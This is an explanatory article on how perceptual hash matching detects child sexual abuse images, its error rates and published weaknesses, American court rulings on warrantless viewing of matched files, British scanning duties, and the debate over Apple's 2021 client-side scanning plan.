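PhotoDNA's general approach is public. According to Ofcom, it belongs to a family of hashes that divide a small, grey version of the picture into squares and calculate a number for each. PhotoDNA appears to measure the edges in each square, where brightness changes sharply. The hash is a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Outsiders learned more in 2021, when what seemed to be a copy of the software leaked. For video, PhotoDNA hashes a sample of the frames, while Meta's video hash also captures how the picture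 changes over time.

Secrecy makes the software harder to attack, but it stops independent researchers from measuring how often it makes ordinary mistakes. McKeown and Buchanan left PhotoDNA out of their study because they could not readily get it.

### Who builds the hash lists

NCMEC runs the main American hash list. Its staff review images from the CyberTipline and other sources, and add a hash once several reviewers agree that the image is CSAM. NCMEC also hosts separate lists where companies share hashes of images that their own moderators have judged illegal.

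The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) builds its list from images that its analysts find online or that members of the public report. The analysts grade each image by the severity of the abuse, using English courts' sentencing categories. Police forces across the UK add images from seized devices to the Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) and grade them, so that officers elsewhere do not have to view and grade the same images. The IWF's analysts have also hashed images from CAID for its list.

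A match therefore means that somebody has judged the image illegal under a particular country's law, and the English and American definitions differ.

People can use NCMEC's Take It Down service to report sexual images of themselves from when they were under 18. It received more than 48,000 reports in 2023, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024). The person's own device calculates a PDQ hash and sends only the hash, so nobody at NCMEC sees the picture before participating platforms start looking for it. This protects victims' privacy, but it makes a hash from this service weaker evidence of a crime than one from NCMEC's reviewed list.

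Listing a lawful picture by mistake can do more damage than a chance resemblance between two pictures, because every copy of the listed picture will match. People find these mistakes when two graders disagree, or when a moderator looks at a matching picture and sees that it is lawful. NCMEC has also had an outside company, Concentrix, audit its list, and the company found that 99.99 percent of the images and videos it reviewed were CSAM under federal law. A list of five million files with the same accuracy would still contain about 500 mistakes.

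Few other people could repeat such an audit. Ofcom points out that it can be impossible to check why a hash is on a list when possessing the original file is illegal. A journalist who suspected that someone had added lawful pictures to a list, by mistake or on purpose, would see only strings of numbers.

### False matches and misses

A false match occurs when the software matches an innocent picture to one on the list. A miss occurs when it fails to recognise a copy of a listed picture. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false matches.

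This happens quickly in the eight-bit example. Half of the weights are above the median, so every hash has four 1s and four 0s, which leaves 70 possible hashes.

| Threshold | Re-saved copy, 2 bits away | Possible hashes that would match the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missed | 1 of 70 (1%) |
| 2 | Found | 17 of 70 (24%) |
| 4 | Found | 53 of 70 (76%) |

Eight bits are too few, but with 256 the software can tolerate many differences and still reject nearly all unrelated pictures. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which each bit is an independent toss of a fair coin. For a 256-bit hash and a threshold of 30, the chance of a false match is the sum of C(256, i) / 2²⁵⁶ for i from 0 to 30, where C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits differ. This is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

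Real pictures produce false matches far more often than that because many have similar layouts. For example, *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training AI models, reports false matches from pHash, a 64-bit relative of PDQ, among pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Perceptual hashes are based on the arrangement of light and dark, so pictures of different objects in the same position can have similar hashes.

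Measured error rates also depend on what researchers count as a different picture. In *A-Tag* (2026), a test of a file-tagging system, eight of about 20 million supposedly unrelated pairs fell within 30 bits of each other. All eight were duplicates or near-duplicates.

Even a very low error rate produces many false matches if a platform scans enough images. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a million, scanning a billion innocent images would produce 1,000 false matches.

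The share of matches that are false depends on how many illegal images are on the platform. If users also upload 10,000 copies of listed images and the software finds 90 percent of them, it reports 9,000 correct matches alongside the 1,000 false ones, so one match in ten is false. If they upload only 100 copies, it reports 90 correct matches, and more than nine in ten are false. The same software could therefore be fairly reliable on a service where many people trade abuse images and mostly wrong on one where hardly anyone does.

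Published error rates can also mislead because researchers often give them per comparison. A platform compares each picture with every hash on the list, so the expected number of false matches per innocent picture is the error rate multiplied by the length of the list. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) makes this point about registries of published media. With ten million entries, an error rate of one in ten million per comparison would produce an average of one false match per innocent picture. To wrongly match only one innocent picture in a million, the software would need an error rate of one in ten trillion per comparison.

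### Edited copies

The changes a picture normally undergoes as people share it have little effect on its perceptual hash. Dalins and his colleagues, two of whom worked for the Australian Federal Police, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96 percent of the hashes stayed within 30 bits of the original, and about 95 percent did not change. In McKeown and Buchanan's tests, heavy compression changed an average of about 2 bits of the hash, and enlarging the picture by half changed about 6.

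PDQ does much worse when an edit changes the picture's content or layout. Dalins and colleagues found that catching more of these copies would require storing extra hashes and raising the threshold to nearly 60, which would produce more false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied many kinds of edits to product photographs and set each method's threshold to allow one false match in ten million comparisons. PDQ detected 49.5 percent of the edited copies, while the best of the newer methods, which use neural networks, detected 75.5 percent. These figures don't measure the share of abuse images that platforms catch, because the researchers chose the mix of edits and included some severe ones.

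People may also alter a picture on purpose to fool the software. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups showed that the perceptual hashes then in use could be fooled this way. Jain and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could make more than 99.9 percent of test images escape detection while keeping their content recognisable. According to McKeown and Buchanan's summary of that study, a threshold loose enough to catch the altered images would have produced too many false matches. Prokos and colleagues found that both PhotoDNA and PDQ were vulnerable. They also showed that an attacker could make an innocent-looking picture match a listed hash, although this was somewhat harder with PDQ.

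These results came from laboratories, and in 2022 Ofcom found a lack of evidence on whether such attacks would work at scale against real systems. Companies that scan on their own servers can keep the hash list secret. They can also have a person check matches, which protects the owner of an innocent picture that someone has tampered with. The list is harder to keep secret if matching happens on users' devices, as Apple once proposed.

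Researchers have since tried to build stronger hashes. Singhi and colleagues trained a neural network on deliberately altered images to produce DinoHash, and reported that its hashes kept 12 percent more bits unchanged through edits than earlier methods did. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, DinoHash ranked the correct original first 77 percent of the time, against 58 percent for PDQ. But at the strict error rate, it detected only 23.7 percent of the edited copies, less than half of PDQ's share. A DinoHash hash has only 96 bits, which probably leaves less room to separate copies from lookalikes.

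*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to protect eight existing neural-network hashes without retraining them. Attackers who knew everything about the system escaped detection 98.6 percent of the time on average without the defence and 11.8 percent with it. For attackers without inside knowledge, the rate fell from 20.6 to 1.3 percent.

This defence would be difficult to use against CSAM. One part makes tiny changes to a picture before its owner publishes it, which is possible for a news photograph but not for abuse images already in circulation. The other part repeatedly compares slightly altered versions of both pictures, so someone would need the original abuse image, or hashes prepared from it in advance. The success rates are for the two parts together.

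Any new hashing method also needs a new list of hashes. Nobody can convert a PhotoDNA hash into a DinoHash one, so an organisation that holds the original images would have to process them all again. NCMEC and the police could do this, but most platforms could not, because they hold only the hashes.

### What a hash gives away

Organisations share hashes partly because a hash is supposed to reveal nothing about the picture it was made from. Microsoft initially said that nobody could reconstruct an image from its PhotoDNA hash, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). The Take It Down website gave its users a similar assurance.

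Hawkes and colleagues tested this by training an image generator on 1,000 photographs of celebrities, each paired with its hash. They then gave it hashes of photographs that were not in the training set. It produced approximate faces, often with the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, from PhotoDNA, PDQ and two other kinds of hash. PhotoDNA hashes arguably revealed the most about the original photographs. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015.

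The generator was trained only on faces, so some of the likeness came from what it had learned about faces in general. The study does not show that a stranger could identify a victim from a hash alone, but someone who already suspected who was in the picture might learn enough to feel sure. The researchers reasonably conclude that organisations should protect hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

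Possessing a hash list is almost certainly not illegal in itself under English law. The law treats data as a photograph if it is "capable of conversion into a photograph", but a generator that works from a hash produces only a guess at the original picture.

### Images that are not on any list

Hash matching cannot find a picture that nobody has listed. Ramachandran (2026), in *CaseLinker*, calls this a fundamental limit of tools such as PhotoDNA. Matching therefore works best on old images, which may have been circulating for years, and cannot detect the first pictures of a child whose abuse is happening now, which police most need to find quickly.

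AI-generated images make this limit more serious, because a person with an image generator can make thousands of new pictures in a day, each with its own hash, and may never share most of them. Once an analyst has listed an AI-generated image, software can recognise copies of it as it would for any other picture.

To look for abuse images that are not on a list of known images, companies use classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. The company decides how high that estimate must be before it acts. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook chart that ranks methods from exact matching to machine learning. The methods at the machine-learning end catch more but need more computing power.

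Classifying an image is harder than matching its hash. A classifier may have to distinguish a teenager from a young-looking adult, or abuse from a photograph that a parent took for a doctor. If it wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a thousand, a billion innocent pictures would produce a million false alarms. Training and testing a classifier also requires abuse images, which is why Thorn has to rely on partners. Classifiers that detect AI-generated images, like the one Singhi and colleagues built for pictures missing from their database, estimate whether a picture is synthetic, not whether it shows abuse.

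If a picture correctly matches a reviewed hash list, somebody has already examined the image and judged it illegal. A classifier, however, may flag a picture that only its owner has seen, and someone else then has to look at it to find out whether it is illegal.

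## Platform scanning, mandatory reports and the private-search doctrine

In the United States, a hash match on an online service usually reaches the police through NCMEC. The company running the service reports the match to NCMEC's CyberTipline, NCMEC determines which police force should handle it, and officers there identify the user and apply for search warrants. At some point a government official opens the files, and courts disagree about whether the official needs a warrant first.

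### One report, from upload to arrest

*United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), a judgment of the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, describes how Google handled 156 files that someone uploaded to a new Google Drive account on September 20, 2019. The account was active for less than half an hour. Google's software matched all 156 to hashes on the company's own list. A Google reviewer opened 31 of them and judged that each appeared to be CSAM. On September 23 Google reported all 156 to NCMEC, noting which ones the reviewer had seen.

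An NCMEC employee opened the same 31 files and no others. The report included the uploader's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, and the employee traced the address to Bedford County, Virginia. The sheriff's office there received the report in the autumn but did not act on it until April 2020. An investigator then sent the internet provider an administrative subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval, and learned that the subscriber lived in Chesapeake, elsewhere in the state.

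In Chesapeake, Detective Jennifer Rider opened at least three files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed. She described them in her applications for warrants to search the Google account and, months later, the house. Police searched ten devices belonging to a couple and their two young children and found nothing. The father mentioned that an older son, Nico Lowers, had recently moved to North Carolina. Lowers let officers there search his phone, which held four deleted videos, and he confessed in December 2020. He received an eight-year sentence for more than 1,000 illegal images on a flash drive and a hard drive in his apartment, not for the files Google had reported.

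Some reports reach the police before anyone has looked at the files. *United States v. Johnson* (Pan, 2026) describes a case in which Google's software sent 19 reports about a man in Washington, D.C., and NCMEC's computers forwarded them automatically. The first person to open any of his files was a police detective.

### What companies have to report

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online provider to report an apparent CSAM offence to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. The provider does not have to look for offences. As Pan notes, no law requires Google to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for CSAM.

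Congress strengthened the reporting duty in May 2024 with the REPORT Act, or U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024).

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Offences a provider must report | CSAM offences | Also sex trafficking of children and enticing a child into sexual activity |
| How long a provider must keep the reported material | 90 days | One year, or longer if the provider chooses |
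| Maximum fine for a first failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users; $600,000 for a smaller one |
| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $1 million, or $850,000 for a smaller provider |

The Lowers case shows why the longer storage period matters. The old 90-day period ended in December 2019, about four months before anyone in Bedford County acted on the report. The Act also gives limited legal protection to victims who send NCMEC images of their own abuse, and to contractors that handle the material for NCMEC. Those contractors must encrypt the images and have a security audit every year.

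The fines apply only to a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report. A company that never scans will seldom know of anything to report, so higher fines give it no reason to start scanning and might even discourage it slightly. Companies mostly scan for other reasons. One commercial reason, according to Thacker, is that customers may leave a service known as a haven for CSAM.

### Why Congress has not required scanning

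The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant to search someone's private files. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative. But if Congress ordered companies to scan every upload, they would be searching on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any reason to suspect most of their users. Courts would probably find that unconstitutional, and defendants could ask them to exclude the files the scans flagged and much of the evidence found as a result. A scanning mandate could therefore leave prosecutors with fewer usable cases than they have now.

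Strong official encouragement may be enough to create the same problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed, but did not require, railway companies to carry out. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made plain that it wanted them done.

Defendants have argued that Google, too, acts for the government. Courthouse News reports that Wisconsin's highest court unanimously rejected this argument in February 2026, holding that Google was a private actor when it scanned Andreas Rauch Sharak's account. In another Wisconsin case, the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability's *PPSA Amicus Brief* (2026) emphasises that the government compels companies to report what they find. That is true, but the duty to report does not require companies to search, and a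 company can avoid most reporting by not searching. The argument would be much stronger if officials threatened companies that stopped scanning.

### Repeating a private search

Under the private-search doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made without getting a warrant, but they may not go beyond it. The doctrine rests mainly on two Supreme Court cases about packages.

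In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of obscene films went to the wrong recipient, who opened the packages and found explicit descriptions on the boxes. The recipient held a film up to the light but could not make out what was on it. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Court held that this was a new search, because until then people could only infer what the films showed.

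In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, put them back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent reopened the parcel and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the agent did not need a warrant, because there was a "virtual certainty" that the parcel held nothing else of significance and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

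A file that a Google employee has opened is much like the parcel in *Jacobsen*. In Rauch Sharak's case, an employee had viewed the flagged files before Google reported them, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026), so an officer who viewed the same files was repeating the employee's search. Cases are harder when only a computer has examined the files.

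### Files that nobody has opened

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that NCMEC counts as part of the government, because Congress has given it duties and powers that private bodies do not have. The analyst had also gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email and the other three attachments, which might have contained something private and lawful, so the accuracy of AOL's one match hardly mattered. The ruling helps explain why the NCMEC employee in the Lowers case opened only the 31 files that Google's reviewer had seen.

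*Ackerman* did not settle whether an official may open just the matching file. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), Microsoft's PhotoDNA software had matched files in a man's cloud storage, and a Texas detective opened them without a warrant. The Fifth Circuit allowed this, comparing it to the drug test in *Jacobsen* because the detective merely confirmed what the match had already indicated. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), after a Kentucky detective opened two files that Google had matched in a Gmail account. Both courts relied on the near-perfect accuracy of hash matching, and the Sixth Circuit left it to the defendant to show that the technology was unreliable.

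In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a San Diego officer opened email attachments that nobody at Google or NCMEC had viewed, then described them in detail to get warrants. The court held that he had needed a warrant to open them because Google had told him only the general category of each image, and he learned much more by looking. It also held that the government had to prove the match was reliable. The court vacated Wilson's conviction, although a California appeals court had already upheld the same search in a separate state prosecution.

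In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit considered a file that a man had emailed to his own Google account. The court held that a match may give the police enough grounds for a warrant, but does not allow them to open the file without one. If the government relies on the matching technology, it must also prove that the technology is reliable.

Two more appeals courts took opposite sides in 2026. In March the Fourth Circuit ruled in the Lowers case that Rider should have obtained a warrant. In July the Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026) that an officer did not need a warrant to open a file that Google had identified only by its hash.

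Thacker compares a digital file to a sealed envelope and reasons that Google's reviewer, by opening somebody else's envelope, could not affect Lowers's privacy in his own. Newsom replies that two files with the same hash are the same file, so once a reviewer has judged one copy, an officer learns nothing important by opening another. He also rejects some courts' comparison of a hash to the labels in *Walter*, because a person writes a label to describe what is in a box, whereas a computer calculates a hash from the contents.

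Newsom is right about how an exact hash works, but someone may have added a lawful picture to the hash list by mistake. In *United States v. Holmes* (2024), an FBI agent opened two images after Facebook reported a match, and neither met the federal definition of CSAM. Nothing in the Lowers case indicated that Google keeps the pictures behind its hashes, so opening the user's file may be the only way to check for a mistake, which is a good reason to ask a judge for a warrant first.

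### Exact matches and similar ones

The evidence about accuracy has varied from case to case, even for the same company. At a hearing in Brillhart's case, an investigator testified that files with the same hash are the same file, and nobody contradicted her. In the Lowers case, a Google employee's affidavit described software that finds "exact or very similar" images. The prosecutor told the appeals court that hash matching was accurate to more than one in 9.2 quintillion, then conceded that no expert in the case had provided the figure. Such a figure describes coincidental matches between exact hashes, so a judge cannot use it to estimate how often software that accepts similar images makes a mistake.

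The distinction mattered in Johnson's case because Google's video-matching tool flags a file if any part of it resembles a known video, so it also catches slightly altered versions. Pan knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match, and declined to be the first. But *Reddick* involved a perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, and so did *State v. Gasper*, in which Wisconsin's highest court upheld a warrantless viewing of a file from Snapchat, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). Courts may already have extended the doctrine to inexact matches without discussing the difference.

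Requiring a warrant should not stop many investigations, because a hash match usually justifies one. In Johnson's case a prosecutor told the detective to apply for a warrant to view the reported files. The magistrate judge agreed there were sufficient grounds but refused to sign, because he thought a warrant was unnecessary. Lexipol, a company that trains American police, now advises officers that a hash match is no substitute for a warrant. The extra paperwork could still burden a unit with thousands of reports.

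So far the rule has helped few defendants. The Fourth Circuit upheld Lowers's conviction because too much had happened between Rider's search and the discovery of Lowers's drives. The Second Circuit upheld Maher's conviction because the police had acted in good faith. Pan assumed that the detective had violated Johnson's rights, but upheld the conviction because the detective had later relied on the magistrate judge's advice. Officers will find it harder to claim good faith if they now skip the warrant where an appeals court has required one.

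The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. Gasper asked it to hear his case, and the docket listed his petition for the justices' conference of September 28 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Gasper v. Wisconsin*, 2026). In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the Wisconsin Department of Justice urged the justices to refuse, arguing in part that Gasper had not yet been convicted and that the files found on his phone would remain in evidence whatever they decided.

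Adam Blocker's petition, filed in October, could have wider effects. It asks whether the police may search a customer's files without a warrant because the customer accepted terms of service that let the company review and disclose them. If so, the police would often not need the private-search doctrine. Thacker rejected that argument by comparing the customer to a hotel guest, who expects housekeeping to come in but does not expect the police to search the room. Blocker relies on *Chatrie v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that people do not give up their privacy against the government just by using a phone in ordinary ways.

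### The British duties

Parliament has more freedom than Congress to require scanning, since British courts cannot strike down its Acts. English judges do not have to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, though they can if using it would make a trial unfair. Human rights law still requires the state to show that intrusions on private life are proportionate.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content to take proportionate steps against illegal material. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, publishes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying. The first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. They recommend perceptual hash matching for CSAM on:

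- services with more than seven million monthly UK users and at least a medium risk of hosting such images;
- services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and a high risk;
- file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk, whatever their size.

A company may choose another method if it can show that the method meets its duties under the Act. If the company does not meet those duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. During 2025 Ofcom investigated several file-sharing services, some of which adopted hash matching while others blocked British users.

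The British requirement covers less than Google scans voluntarily. The Act does not allow Ofcom's codes to recommend this kind of scanning for private communications, so an unshared folder like the one in the Lowers case would probably fall outside the codes.

The Act also requires companies to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency. British companies must report all such content they detect. Foreign companies must report content linked to the UK unless they already report it elsewhere, so an American company that reports it to NCMEC need not also report it to the agency. The duty depended on separate regulations about the form and timing of reports, and it lagged behind Ofcom's codes.

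In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services should also use technology to look for CSAM that is not on any list, despite the greater risk of error.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the parents used his phone to take them. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. The phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled the father's account. Kashmir Hill reported his story in the *New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

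The pictures were new, so a classifier had flagged them rather than a hash match. A Google employee had then looked at them, and Google had reported Mark to NCMEC. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his internet records and for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore the account. He lost years of emails and family photographs, and his phone number, which Google also provided.

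A second father, Cassio, went through much the same thing in Houston that month, after taking photographs that a paediatrician had requested. He was buying a house at the time and using his Gmail address for the purchase. The police cleared him quickly once he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he did not get his account back either.

A stricter private-search rule would not have helped either man. A Google employee had viewed Mark's photographs, so the police could look at them without a warrant even under the Fourth Circuit's rule. The police obtained warrants before searching the rest of his account, but this did little to protect his privacy because the report made the search look justified.

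Google stood by its decisions. Claire Lilley, who ran its child-safety operations, said the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. They had also flagged a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the account to check, but thought it must have been an innocent family moment. Fallon McNulty, who managed the CyberTipline, said NCMEC's staff generally escalate exploitative images they have not seen before, because the child may still be in danger.

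McNulty's answer is a good reason for NCMEC to pass on a new image even when its meaning is uncertain. A reviewer who sees only a picture often cannot tell why someone took it, while the police can ask the parents and the doctor. American law also encourages companies to report, because they risk a large fine for knowingly withholding a report and have broad protection from lawsuits over reports they make. Neither point explains why Google kept the accounts closed after the police had cleared both men. By then Google had information its reviewers had lacked, and it could have restored the accounts and still reported any real abuse it found later.

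## Scanning encrypted messages and personal devices

Google could check Mark's photographs because it could read the copies on its servers. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's device scrambles each message and only the devices in the conversation have the key to unscramble it. The company passes on what looks like random data. The hash of that data is unrelated to the hash of the picture inside it, so the company can't detect listed pictures by comparing hashes on its servers.

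### Moving the check to the device

Client-side scanning means checking files on the user's own device, usually before the device encrypts and sends them. Fourteen security researchers describe the usual plan in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). A company chooses a hashing method, and a body such as NCMEC or the IWF uses it to produce a hash list. The company then installs the list on people's devices through ordinary software updates. Designers have several choices to make:

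| Design choice | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Where the list sits | On the device in readable form; on the device in scrambled form; on a server | Outsiders can inspect a readable list, but so can offenders |
| Who learns of a match | Only the user; a parent; the company; the police | A warning on the screen accuses nobody, while a report can start an investigation |
| What triggers a report | One match; a set number of matches; a reviewer's confirmation | A higher bar protects innocent users but misses people with only a few images |

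Apple already runs a mild form of client-side scanning called Communication Safety. It checks pictures that a child sends or receives, blurs any in which it detects nudity and shows a warning, but does not notify Apple. Abelson and colleagues say that their objections to client-side scanning apply no matter who learns of a match. That seems too strong for a warning that never leaves the phone, though a later software update could add reporting.

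### Apple's 2021 proposal

In August 2021 Apple announced a much more ambitious system for photographs that American customers uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple held the keys to these photographs, so it could have scanned them on its servers as Google does. It chose to do the matching on the phone so that it would learn nothing about pictures that were not on the list. The system would have worked like this:

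1. Apple would take only hashes that appeared on the lists of at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. It would scramble them with a secret key and put the result on every iPhone.
2. When a customer uploaded a photograph, the phone would calculate its hash with NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash. It would use the hash and the scrambled list to create an encrypted "safety voucher" containing a small copy of the picture. The customer could not find out whether the picture had matched.
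3. Apple's server would try to open the outer layer of each voucher, which was possible only if the photograph matched.
4. Each matching voucher would contain one share of a second key, which Apple needed to see the small copies. Apple could work out the key from 30 shares but not from 29.
5. An Apple employee would then look at the copies. If they showed CSAM, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

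The phone splits the key using geometry. If the threshold were two, the phone could draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and put a different point from the line in each voucher. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one voucher reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

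Apple reported that NeuralHash wrongly matched three of 100 million innocent photographs in its tests. The company assumed a much higher error rate, one in a million, and set the threshold at 30 matches so that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. At that error rate, a customer with 100,000 photographs has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one false match, but a negligible chance of 30. A system that acted on a single match would therefore expose many innocent people's pictures to a reviewer.

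This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. Someone who takes 40 nearly identical photographs of one scene could get 40 false matches at once. The reviewer would see that the pictures were innocent, but a stranger would still have looked at them. The threshold also weakens child protection, because Apple would not report a customer with 29 known abuse images.

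Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others had made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch these false matches. It postponed the system in September 2021 after protests from researchers and civil-liberties groups, and dropped it in December 2022, when it also began offering optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs. In 2023 Apple made much the same argument as its critics had in 2021, telling a campaign group that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance of other content.

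Two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in 2024 over its decision to abandon NeuralHash, saying that people had stored and shared images of their childhood abuse on iCloud. They sought $32.8 billion for a group of 2,680 victims. Apple told the court that it had abandoned NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026).

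In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case for good (Mendes, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit accusing Apple of failing to stop CSAM on iCloud*). She relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and noted that federal law does not require Apple to look for CSAM. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reports that she said the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act. The victims' lawyer said they were considering an appeal.

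West Virginia's attorney general filed a similar suit in February 2026, and it was still pending in July. A court order requiring Apple to scan could face the same Fourth Amendment objection as a scanning mandate from Congress.

### The argument for scanning

Child-protection bodies such as the IWF, the European Commission and a series of British ministers have supported scanning private messages, and some of them have wanted it to include encrypted ones. Priti Patel, then the UK's home secretary, urged Apple in 2021 to see its plan through. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

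1. Offenders share abuse images in private messages, and encryption stops companies from finding them.
2. Software can recognise the images without exposing anyone's other messages.
3. Law and good design can confine the software to child sexual abuse.
4. The harm to children is serious enough to justify checking everyone's messages.

There is good evidence that scanning private messages produces many reports. In December 2020 a change in EU privacy law made such scanning legally doubtful, and Facebook stopped scanning in Europe. NCMEC recorded a 58 percent fall in EU-related reports over the next 18 weeks. The Anderegg investigation also began with a direct message that Meta could read.

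Encryption does not prevent all detection, however. WhatsApp made about 1.4 million reports to NCMEC in 2023, based on sources such as users' complaints and unencrypted profile pictures. But people who willingly exchange abuse images are unlikely to report each other.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the IWF maintains companies already match known images successfully and that doing so protects users' privacy. Apple's design supports the privacy claim, at least in that Apple would have seen nothing in an account below the threshold. Abelson and colleagues answer that encryption is "moot" if software has already checked the message, and they call client-side scanning bulk interception spread across people's devices. Supporters judge privacy mostly by whether another person sees an innocent message, while critics also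 care about who controls the software on the phone.

By December 1, 2026, 594 scientists and researchers had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). It compares client-side scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. The comparison is unfair to a system that looks only for known images, because nobody would see the pictures that don't match. It fits better when software looks for new images or for grooming (an adult approaching a child online to abuse them), because somebody has to look at whatever the software flags.

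Errors are also much more common in that kind of scanning. According to the letter, nobody can yet build a reliable detector for new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent, and even that rate would expose intimate information about millions of innocent people to the authorities. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Europol, the EU's police agency, which searches text for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They argue that a similar search on everyone's phones would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

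Their security objection is that a scanner gives attackers a new target on a device that is harder to protect than a company's servers. A hacker, a corrupt employee or a controlling partner might misuse it. They cite EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers. French and Dutch police took over its update server and used it to send out a doctored version of the app. Supporters can reply that phones already run a great deal of software that updates itself, so one more program may not add much risk. That may be true of a program that only shows warnings, but one that can send private pictures to somebody else is more dangerous if an attacker gains control of it.

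The letter and *Bugs in our Pockets* say that people can evade scanning, and some determined offenders surely would. But Google and Meta catch large numbers of people even though their scanning is publicly known, so a scanner on phones would probably catch many careless offenders too.

The letter's signatories would rather limit scanning to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. This would protect nearly everyone else, but police often have no suspect until a company reports a match. Targeted scanning would help them investigate known suspects but do much less to find abusers whom nobody suspects.

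### Whether the scope would widen

Critics' most important objection is that a scanner built for abuse images would not stay limited to them. Once phones have the software, making it look for something else may only require adding entries to its list of hashes. A company can refuse to build a scanner by saying it has no such system, but it has a weaker excuse for refusing to add entries to one it already runs. The phone's owner would see only scrambled hashes and could not tell what had changed.

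In 2021, Apple proposed safeguards to stop governments from adding other material to the list of pictures its phones would scan for. It would use a hash only if organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, so no single government could add a picture through its own organisation. Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole list, so that customers could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. This would make it hard to target one dissident with a special list, but customers could not use the fingerprint to find out what the listed pictures showed. Apple promised to refuse government demands to add other material, but Abelson and colleagues point out that several governments already have laws to make companies repurpose their scanning systems.

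Scanning on companies' servers has expanded to new kinds of material, which gives critics some support. Hash matching first became widespread for finding CSAM, and in 2016 several large platforms agreed to share hashes of terrorist material as well. In 2025 Ofcom proposed using hash matching against terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent. In the EU negotiations, at least nine countries want companies to be able to look for new images and grooming as well as known images, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*.

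These examples show that scanning tends to spread to other kinds of content, but none involves a democracy using it against lawful dissent. Governments proposed or debated most of these changes in public. The danger is greater in countries where the government can order a company to search for political or LGBTQ material, and Apple sells the same phones there.

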